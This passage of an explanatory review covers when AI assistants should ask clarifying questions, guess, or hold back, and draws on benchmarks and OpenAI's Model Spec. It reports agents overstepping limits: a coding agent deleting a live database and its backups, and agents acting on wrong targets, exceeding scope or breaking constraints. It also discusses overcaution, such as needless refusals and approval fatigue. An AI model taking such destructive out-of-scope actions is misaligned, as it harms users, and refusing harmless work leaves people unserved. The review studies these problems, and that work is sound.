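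*ClarifyMT-Bench* includes less helpful users. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, nearly all written by language models, and continues each one with replies from six types of simulated user. Asked for the details of a three-day trip, the precise user gives a city, dates and a budget. Another says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring", one asks whether Japan is safe, one contradicts themselves about the budget, and one wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower. The last says "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." The assistant should answer the precise user and the one who refuses to clarify, and ask the other four again.

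Models asked far more often in this test than in VagueBench. On the first turn, when every request is ambiguous, the ten models asked 53 to 89 per cent of the time. Their instructions were to ask about anything unclear and to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", which probably explains much of the difference. That format also left little room for an answer with a stated assumption.

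The models were worse at deciding when to stop asking. With users who refused to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice only 14.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35.6 per cent, because they tended to keep asking. Qwen-2.5-7B did best with these users, at 72.9 per cent, but it answered too soon when users were vague and got only 36.5 per cent of those cases right. By the third turn, its overall accuracy had fallen from 87.4 to 20.9 per cent. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell less, from 77.7 to 55.9 per cent.

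Supporters of asking can accept these results without giving up their position. A user who says "anything is fine" has answered the question by giving the assistant permission to guess. The assistant should then choose and proceed. The user has only had to write one short message, and the assistant now knows that a wrong guess about the destination matters less than it might have.

Users who don't yet know what they want are a harder case. VagueBench gives its simulated user a fixed set of preferences, but Zhang and colleagues point out that when people shop, their preferences may appear or change along the way. An open question such as "What are you looking for?" won't help these users much, but one with options, such as "somewhere quiet enough to talk business, or somewhere lively?", might draw out a preference they hadn't thought to mention. The assistant doesn't have to ask about every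 missing detail. For the dinner in Palo Alto, it could ask about the occasion and the budget in one message, then let the user decide the rest by looking through a list of restaurants.

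## The case for weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

Most people who favour guessing still want the assistant to ask when a wrong guess would cause a lot of trouble, and most who favour asking let it guess once the user says that anything is fine. Others think these exceptions matter more than the defaults. They want the assistant to estimate, for each request, how much lost time or trouble each response would cause the user on average, and to choose the response that would cause the least.

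Suppose the assistant's best guess about the user's meaning is right with probability p. A wrong guess costs the user L minutes, and a question takes c minutes to read and answer. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average. If the assistant asks, the user always spends c minutes. With probability q the reply settles the matter. Otherwise the assistant falls back on its best guess, which is still wrong with probability 1 − p, so asking costs c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

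q(1 − p)L > c

The left-hand side is the time a question saves on average, and the right-hand side is the time it takes. Suppose q is 0.9, a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 1. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure of its reading, a question saves 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 95 per cent sure, a question saves only 0.45 minutes, so it should guess. If a wrong guess would waste 600 minutes, a question saves 27 minutes even at 95 per cent, so it should ask. The break-even point is about 89 per cent confidence when a mistake wastes 10 minutes and 99.8 per cent when it wastes 600.

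L is an average over users who notice the mistake and users who don't. Suppose six in ten notice and spend 2 minutes correcting it, while the other four lose 22 minutes each. L is then 10 minutes. If the assistant states its assumption and nine in ten users notice the mistake as a result, L falls to 4 minutes. At 80 per cent confidence, a question then saves only 0.72 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so an assistant that says what it assumed can guess more often. A question also saves less when q is low. If the user replies in a language the model knows poorly and the reply settles the matter only half the time, a question in the original example saves exactly the minute it takes.

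The assistant can also answer several readings at once. Suppose that covering the two most likely readings gives 95 per cent of users what they wanted and adds 20 seconds of reading. At 80 per cent confidence and with L at 10 minutes, the user loses 50 seconds on average, compared with 72 seconds if the assistant asks and 2 minutes if it guesses. If a voice assistant needs an extra minute and a half to speak both answers, asking is faster on average. Covering several readings also rarely works for actions, since the assistant can't send one package to both 15 and 50 Oak Street.

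### From calendars to assistance games

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described an early use of this idea in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in their calendar. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

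To choose between these, Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when they don't. Suppose the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 20 per cent, act if it is above 80 per cent, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only between 40 and 60 per cent.

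The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require more certainty before opening one. The window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. LookOut could also do less when it had less information. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

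Horvitz had to build the option of asking into LookOut. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting in which a machine has a reason to ask without a separate reward for asking. In this setting, now called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine does better if it finds out, whether by asking, watching the person or trying something.

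In one of their examples, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. If every value of θ is equally likely, making 90 of one item is worth 45 on average, so the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever the person prefers. Making some of each resembles answering several readings of a request at once. If the robot could learn θ first, it would make 90 of one item whenever the preference was strong enough, and the average value would rise to about 68. A question that reveals θ is therefore worth asking if it costs less than about 18. In the original example, the robot learns by watching the person make two items instead of asking, but the information is useful for the same reason.

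Developers have usually trained assistants on people's ratings of single responses. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that this discourages clarifying questions. They instead trained an assistant through an assistance game, in which it helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. A simulated builder finished 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions alone, and 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant's help. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

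The assistant could only move and place or break blocks, so the experiment is better evidence for learning from corrections than for asking questions. The method also depends on an accurate model of how people behave, because an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may fail to help real builders even if it helps the simulated one.

### Working out what a question is worth

The simple rule treats all questions alike, but an assistant that can ask anything has to choose which question to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

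The value of a question, before subtracting its cost, is

V(a | h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × max E[U(y) | h, a, o] − max E[U(y) | h], summed over all replies o

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is a possible reply, and U(y) is how much the user would value the result y. Each "max" picks the result with the highest expected value. The formula gives what researchers call the value of information, which is the difference between the best the assistant can expect to do after hearing the reply and the best it can expect to do now. A question has no value if every reply would lead to the same answer, even if the reply tells the assistant a lot about the user. For example, asking what a user means by "tallest building" may be pointless because the same building could be the tallest by every definition.

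*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for existing language models. Suppose a user asks "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The model first lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying, and asks the best question only if the result is better than answering now.

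If the user can correct a wrong answer, the model also simulates the correction and counts the information it would provide. The calculation therefore includes the main argument for guessing, which is that an answer the user can easily correct gets some of the information a question would.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the procedure on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user and a second model that scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. With the procedure and a tight limit on words, it asked 1.9 questions on average and scored 0.537, about a third of the way between those two scores. With a looser limit, it asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, so the later questions helped far less than the first ones.

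A variant that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty asked up to nine and scored no higher than 0.540. It asked nearly as many when users could correct answers. Allowing corrections cut the value-of-information procedure's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 under the loosest word limit, with 1.3 corrections. When users could correct answers, the simpler method, prompting the model to reason before each step, scored about as well as the procedure but needed 5.1 questions and corrections, compared with 2.2 to 4.1 for the procedure, so most of the benefit was in saving the user effort.

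They also tested household tasks such as making an omelette for someone who drinks non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B, the procedure satisfied about half of the user's preferences. A policy of always asking satisfied roughly as many but required eleven times as many questions. When the model also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions. The examples presumably helped it guess what this user would like, so it had less to ask about.

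More reasoning alone did not have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

Answering several interpretations of a question at once did surprisingly well. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given time to reason but could not ask questions, it scored higher than every method that could ask. Its answer to the Santa question listed the actors from four versions of the story. But the scoring did not penalize length, so this result mostly shows how well the approach does when the extra reading is ignored.

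### Learning which questions to ask

Simulating replies takes a lot of computation, so M R and colleagues tried to train a model to recognise valuable questions directly. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model asked questions, and a simulated user who knew the full description answered only what it asked. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it had recovered.

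With one question allowed per hidden detail, the small open model Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7 per cent of the details before training and 78.2 per cent afterwards. When it couldn't ask anything, training made no real difference (14.8 per cent before and 13.6 per cent after), so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

However, the training limited the number of questions rather than penalizing each one, which teaches a model which questions to ask but not whether another is worth the user's time. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any point, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, while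 the version trained only with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

They then ran a study with 76 people, who each tried to recreate photographs by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. People answered 2.81 questions per image with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, took 440 seconds instead of 534, and ended up with images closer to the originals. Because people stopped when they no longer thought answering was worthwhile, the assistant didn't have to estimate how much of a burden another question would be. But users can't know what the next question would have been or what mistake it might have prevented. The participants also had the photograph in front of them, which made the questions easier to answer than they would be for someone with only a vague idea of what they wanted.

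### Giving the model the costs

Another approach is to tell the model how much questions and long answers cost. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give a model two numbers with each request, and reward it according to

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. Training deducted 0, 2 or 20 points for each question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points for each word. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it when the penalty is 2 points but not when it is 20. If covering a second reading would also raise accuracy by 10 points and take 12 more words, the model should cover it at 0.7 points per word (8.4 points in total) but not at 5 (60 points).

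For each request and pair of costs, Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations between the model, Gemma 2 9B, and a second model that played the user. They sorted the conversations by whether Gemma asked a question first and whether it answered one reading of the request or several. They then trained Gemma on the best conversations from whichever of these four approaches earned the highest average reward. Averaging kept it from learning a bad approach that had succeeded once by luck.

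They tested it on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, whose questions are about financial documents that only the assistant can see. The table gives the average reward over all nine pairs of costs.

| Policy | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer one reading | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
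| Always answer several readings | −46.5 | −25.4 | −21.4 | −4.0 |
| Untrained, told the costs and asked to reason about them | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained to weigh the costs | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

Always asking beat always answering on ambiguous questions about financial documents, but did worse everywhere else. This supports the view that no fixed default suits every request. The trained model beat all the fixed policies, but only part of its advantage in the table came from weighing costs, because training also improved its answers. On clear PACIFIC questions, its accuracy was 79.5, compared with 71.5 for the untrained model that always answered.

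The trained model asked less often when questions cost more and covered fewer readings of a request when words cost more, even at costs that weren't used in training. This is the clearest evidence that it had learned to weigh costs. Telling the untrained model the costs didn't work. On AmbigQA it asked more often when questions cost more, and when it reasoned first, its behaviour hardly depended on the costs. Newer models may handle such instructions better, but a developer who writes "questions are expensive" in a prompt should check that it has the intended effect.

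### Costs that nobody has measured

Berant and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the two costs, and suggest that developers could infer them from users' preferences or feedback. Inferring them is difficult because the cost of a question depends on the person and the situation. Someone driving may prefer a short question to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer to scan a list.

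How we measure the burden of questions also matters. People in the image study answered fewer questions with the trained model and finished sooner, but its questions were longer, and people read and wrote 267 words per image instead of 195. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize words, while Berant and colleagues penalize questions, so their methods could rank these two assistants differently.

A question may also use up attention that the user needs elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for the same user. A question about one task leaves the user less able to help with the others, so it may be better for the agent to search for the missing information itself. But the agent can work on the other tasks while it waits for an answer, so the delay does less harm.

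The harm from a mistake is usually harder to estimate than the inconvenience of a question. An assistant that gives the wrong end date for The Office doesn't know whether the user is settling an argument or writing an encyclopedia entry. Averages are also a poor guide to mistakes that nobody can undo, so some people want a separate rule for those.

Simulated users can also distort the estimates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to read some of the test conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. An assistant that relied on this simulated user would overestimate the harm of guessing.

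### When the estimates go wrong

The rule also needs a reliable p, which models may not be able to supply. High stakes can make mild overconfidence harmless, but not near-certainty. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, it will guess when it should have asked, losing the user 0.8 minutes on average. If a mistake wastes 600 minutes, it will ask anyway, so its overconfidence does no harm. But if it is 99.9 per cent confident and right only 95 per cent of the time, it will guess even when a mistake wastes 600 minutes, losing the user an average of 30 minutes instead of 4.

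An assistant that lists and weights the possible meanings of a request can still leave out the one the user intended. If it then simulates replies to a clarifying question, none of them will come from a user who meant that. It may therefore decide the question isn't worth asking, even though the real reply would have revealed a meaning it hadn't considered.

In theory, setting aside the burden on the user, asking a question can't hurt on average, because the assistant can always ignore the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and chooses from the same answers before and after asking. Real models sometimes do worse after asking. When Berant and colleagues made the untrained Gemma model ask before every answer, its accuracy on clear questions fell from 35.6 to 31.9 on AmbigQA and from 71.5 to 68.9 on PACIFIC, even before any penalty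 for asking. This is consistent with Laban and colleagues' finding that models do worse when a request is spread over several messages. A realistic estimate of a question's downside should include the chance that it makes the answer worse.

In longer conversations, the value of one question can also depend on the next. Suppose a user asks for a summary of "the budget", and there are four equally likely files: this year's and last year's, each as a draft and a final version. Choosing the wrong file wastes 10 minutes, and asking a question takes 3. Guessing loses 7.5 minutes on average. Asking about the year and then guessing the version loses 8 on average, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead will guess. But asking about both the year and the version takes only 6 minutes, and less if both questions fit in one message.

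Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' procedure looks only one question ahead, which they acknowledge is short-sighted. M R and colleagues reward the model only at the end of the conversation, so it can in principle learn to ask a question that becomes useful after the next one. Both methods assume that the user's goal stays the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the goal to change from round to round, so an earlier answer may no longer hold.

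The best time to ask is also uncertain. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that value-of-information theories predict that timing should matter on long tasks, but that earlier work on language-model agents hadn't measured how much. An agent that asks which currency to use before it builds a spreadsheet has no work to redo, but it may not know the question matters until it opens the accounts and finds two currencies.

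## The case for holding back

A user can correct a wrong list of colleges with one word, but can't recover a deleted file that had no backup. PocketOS runs a system that car-rental businesses depend on. In 2026, a coding agent there deleted the live database and its backups while reportedly working on the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of an agent doing a plausible job in the wrong place because its instructions didn't confine it to the right one.

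People who favour holding back think that an assistant unsure of its instructions should say so and not act on the part it is unsure about, especially when the action can't be reversed. If it waits, it can still act once the user has explained. Weighing the expected harms may lead to the same decision, but an agent about to delete the wrong database probably has poor estimates of them.

An assistant that acts on a guess can also act without permission. It may be 90 per cent sure which folder a user wants deleted, but if it picks the wrong one, nobody agreed to that deletion. Ji and colleagues borrow a standard from computer security, under which a system needs to know who is asking, what they want done, to which object and in which environment before it decides whether to allow the action. A vague instruction can leave the action, object and environment unclear.

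Holding back can also work when asking for clarification doesn't. The user may be asleep while the agent runs, or may reply in a language the model would misread again.

### Different ways to hold back

Suppose someone asks an assistant to archive last year's invoices and delete the old client list, but the folder contains two old client lists. The assistant could ask, "There are two old lists, from 2022 and 2023. Which one should I delete?" Like "Who?" in conversation, this question shows which part the assistant didn't understand, and the user can answer it in a word. It works only if the assistant has understood the rest of the request.

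It could also archive the invoices and leave both lists alone. This makes sense as long as the two jobs are independent. If the user says "Copy my photos to the new drive and wipe the old one" and the assistant knows which drive is old but not which is new, wiping the old drive without copying the photos first would destroy them.

The assistant could also postpone the deletion and meanwhile check when anyone last opened each list, so that the user has less to do later. Moving a list to a bin that empties after thirty days is another way to postpone it, and gives the user a month to notice a mistake.

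Refusing outright is the least helpful response, because the user may not know whether the assistant lacked permission, lacked the ability or didn't understand the request. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant that can't do part of a job should say which part, carry out the remaining instructions, and refuse only if there is no way to proceed.

### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

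The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec requires an assistant acting on someone's behalf to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers what the assistant may try to achieve, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. It also has a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new one. The assistant can ask for a wider scope, but it may not go beyond the agreed one even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

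In OpenAI's example, a user planning a business trip to London gives an assistant the dates, hotel area and departure airport, and tells it to book everything through a saved account. Before booking, the assistant sends back its assumptions: it will choose non-stop flights, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. The user never mentioned a budget, so the $4,000 cap limits the cost of a mistake they hadn't thought about. The user can then confirm the whole trip in one reply instead of confirming each booking separately.

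Within the scope, OpenAI wants the assistant to keep side effects small and prefer actions it can easily reverse. Before doing something irreversible, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In another example, a user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI rejects a reply that immediately starts unsubscribing and deleting. The assistant should offer to list the newsletters the user hasn't opened in months and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them.

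The user's request is fairly clear, but the assistant has to guess which newsletters the user doesn't read, and a promotional email may contain a discount code or a receipt. Archiving the emails instead of deleting them makes a wrong guess much less harmful, but it isn't quite what the user asked for and wouldn't help someone who wants to free up storage. This is presumably why the assistant proposes archiving before doing it.

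An agent still need not stop at every gap in its instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents as filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. If doubt remains after the scope is agreed, the 2025 edition allows reasonable assumptions, provided they would be acceptable under any plausible reading and carry no serious risk that the user hasn't approved.

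In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. A user who says "just delete them, I don't need to see the list" has accepted a risk, and it is hard to argue that the assistant should insist on showing the list, though the user may not know about the receipts.

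OpenAI ranks five outcomes for answers, as distinct from actions, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Giving no answer is therefore better than giving a wrong one, even with a hedge. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so an assistant can't use it to decide how sure it should be before answering. It also has no obvious place for a true answer to a misunderstood question, such as "The American series ended in 2013" when the user meant the British version of The Office.

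### How often models hold back

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models in 2025 on questions they should not have answered outright, including some with missing information, such as how far a train travelled given only its speed. Larger models were not much better at holding back, and training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse on average, even in mathematics and science. One likely reason is that such training mostly uses problems that have an answer, so models are seldom rewarded for pointing out that a number is missing. A carefully written instruction helped models hold back. The models tested have since been replaced, and the worst they could do in the test was give a wrong answer.

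Ji and colleagues tested agents that could damage a simulated system. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each job has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared production system. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across versions. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program identified what they had changed by comparing the system before and after.

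The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all runs. An agent chose a wrong target if, for instance, it deleted someone else's branch. It exceeded the scope if it used a broader or more destructive command than the job needed. Some runs fit none of the columns.

| Agent program and model | Only the intended action | Wrong target or excess scope | Asked | Refused | Only analysed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
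| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

Each of the five went beyond what the user wanted in 56 to 68 per cent of the cases where it acted.

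Instructions that were vague about the target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", that share fell to 9 per cent, but the agents still acted in 36 to 81 per cent of runs. Vague wording about the action mattered less, because an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do with it.

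Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would hit a shared system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). This is evidence against expecting agents to weigh possible damage by themselves, and a reason to want a firm rule. What the job gives the agent access to also matters. Agents exceeded the scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs on most kinds of job, but in 60 per cent on deployment and traffic and 77 per cent on infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect far more than the object the user named.

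Agents asked more questions as the target of a request became vaguer, but the rate did not rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 63 per cent of runs when the action was at the second-vaguest level, and in only 50 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that finds several matching branches can ask which one the user means, but has nothing definite to ask about when the aim is vague. With such vague aims, the agents tended to guess or stop at a plan.

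These percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage at work. The researchers produced most of the instructions by swapping phrases in and out of a template, and most of the models were small. Each job has a single correct action, so the scoring may mark a defensible alternative as wrong. A company might also have a person check each command.

### Rules the agent does not know about

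An agent can also do the job the user wanted but break a rule in the process. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats finishing a job and keeping to its rules separately. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing tests, each with one complete instruction and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context includes which files and sources to use, and the constraints cover what the agent may do or look at. In a task about counting the lines in a file, the ambiguous goal was a "suitable" summary, and the version with no goal named the file without saying what to produce.

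The experiment tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four agent programs, three times per instruction, for a total of 20,160 runs. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the job, kept to the rules, and did both, respectively. The last column estimates how often the agent would have done both if someone had answered its questions.

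| Instruction | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

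An unclear goal mostly stopped agents from finishing, but some of these failures were harmless, or even the right behavior. An agent that paused to ask a question counted as unfinished because nobody replied. An agent that wrote a good summary also counted as unfinished if the hidden goal was a line count.

Unclear constraints had almost the opposite effect. Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, they reduced completion by only 2 percentage points but compliance by 73. A user who checks only whether the job is finished would notice nothing wrong. Calling this disobedience would be unfair, though, because the scoring used the full set of rules even when the agent had never received them. The tasks also made violations easy by giving the agent tools that could reach protected information. In one ambiguous version, the instruction forbids "clearly secret" material but describes the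 tools that read user profiles as resources for the job, so even a careful person might have used them.

Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking. When an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and program on the complete instruction. They left all other results unchanged. The estimated gain therefore depends on how often agents asked and how much better they did with complete instructions.

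When the constraints were missing, agents succeeded only in runs where they asked, so asking accounts for the whole gain of 3.2 points. Agents with complete instructions succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs, so a gain this small suggests that agents missing the constraints asked in only about one run in 25. The same calculation suggests that agents missing the goal asked in about three runs in ten. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it usually has no reason to suspect that a rule it hasn't received exists, so most violations happen in runs where it asks nothing.

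The estimate is generous because it assumes that any reply restores all the missing information, so an agent that asked about a file format would also learn which files were off limits. It also assumes that the agent would then do as well as if it had known everything from the start, which Laban and colleagues' experiments with split instructions give reason to doubt.

An agent can discover a rule it didn't suspect by telling the user its plan. If it says it will read the customer profiles to draw up a schedule, the user can object. This is a strong argument for OpenAI's agreed scopes, but it works only if the user knows the rule and reads the plan.

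### When the user does not know either

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so the agent has to find it in the records rather than by asking. Liu and colleagues call this ability outcome alignment.

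One study used 64 tasks in software and research, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two of the five. When the instruction listed all five, eight leading models met them all in 61 to 83 per cent of tasks. With the partial instruction, their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 64 to 11 per cent. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, rather than as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements it met on its first attempt by 16 to 34 points.

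Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence rather than a lack of information. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. They also had three models write a plan before starting work. This didn't raise any model's success rate, apparently because the models stopped investigating too early. But the user did not review those plans, so the result is little evidence of whether agreeing on a scope with the user would help.

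An agent that is unsure can hold back from acting and still investigate, as long as it has permission to read the relevant records, because reading them changes nothing. If it stopped as soon as it was unsure, it would never open the payment records in these tasks. What it finds should probably make it more cautious, not more ambitious. If it wrongly infers a rule against charging twice, it does some unnecessary work, but if it wrongly infers that the owner would also like it to refund earlier customers, the money is gone. OpenAI similarly forbids an assistant to pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor imply.

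### When to stop in a long task

An assistant can hold off on acting without delaying its question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* varied when agents received missing information during long tasks. Learning the goal helped only in roughly the first 10 per cent of the work, while learning about an input, such as which file to use, could still help until about halfway. The effect of learning a constraint depended on whether the agent would have done better by knowing it from the start. The later the information came, the more work agents wasted.

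In 300 sessions where models decided for themselves when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked. A late question about the goal is nearly as bad as a wrong guess, because the agent has already done the work based on a guess.

Permission for an irreversible action is different, because the assistant can ask for it any time before acting, and waiting until the last moment may even be better. At the start of the email clean-up, the assistant can ask only whether it may delete promotional emails. After searching, it can say that it found 412, of which eleven look like receipts, and the user can make a much better decision. Huang and colleagues recommend that agent programs let the model ask for specific missing information before it takes any step that depends on the answer.

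### The price of caution

UnderSpecBench gives a rough idea of how much correct work an agent leaves undone by being cautious. In the same agent program, Haiku 4.5's rate of overstepping was 18 percentage points lower than DeepSeek-v4's, but its rate of carrying out the correct action was also 17 points lower. Haiku often asked a question when it didn't act, so a user who replied could have recovered some of the jobs it missed, while a simple refusal would have left them undone.

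More questions don't guarantee fewer mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex has a built-in action for asking. Yet it overstepped in about 32 per cent of runs in both programs. The extra questions replaced correct actions and unfinished plans, so the agent was apparently asking about the wrong tasks.

Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. If a company asks an agent to close a former employee's account and the agent can't tell which of two accounts the company means, leaving both open may let someone copy confidential files that night. Suspending both until morning would be safer than closing one or leaving both open. A rule against irreversible actions has to cover missed deadlines and open accounts as well as deletions, so the agent still has to do some of the weighing the rule was supposed to avoid.

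People who write in a language the assistant handles poorly, or whose speech it often mishears, will also get far more refusals than people who type fluent English. They may be asking for a recipe or a bus time, where a wrong guess would hardly matter. If the assistant understands part of a harmless request like these, it would usually do better to answer that part and say what it missed.

Frequent requests for approval can also wear down people's attention. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for a mode that asks less. The figure alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, because 93 per cent of the actions may have been fine. Testing that would require knowing how many of the harmful actions people stopped. But someone who has approved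 fifty harmless commands in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will describe a mistaken deletion with no sign of doubt.

One response is to ask for approval only at the few steps that matter, and to name the database in the request and say whether it is live. Another is to rely less on the agent's judgement. Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system block commands such as mass deletions until someone outside the agent confirms them. The block also works when the agent is certain that it has understood the request. However, it stops wanted deletions as well as unwanted ones, and somebody still has to read the prompt.

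## Do models know when they have not understood?

All four views assume that an assistant can tell when it may have misread a request. Researchers have used four methods to test how well models can judge their own understanding.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises an ambiguous request is to ask it whether the request is ambiguous. Another is to get a probability from it, either by asking for a number or by measuring how likely it is to answer "yes". A third is to have the model answer the same question many times, or list what the user might mean, and see how much the results vary. If six out of ten runs give 2013 as the year The Office ended and the other four give 2003, the model is probably switching between the American series and the British one. The last is to look for signs of ambiguity in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the request.

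### Two ways to score confidence

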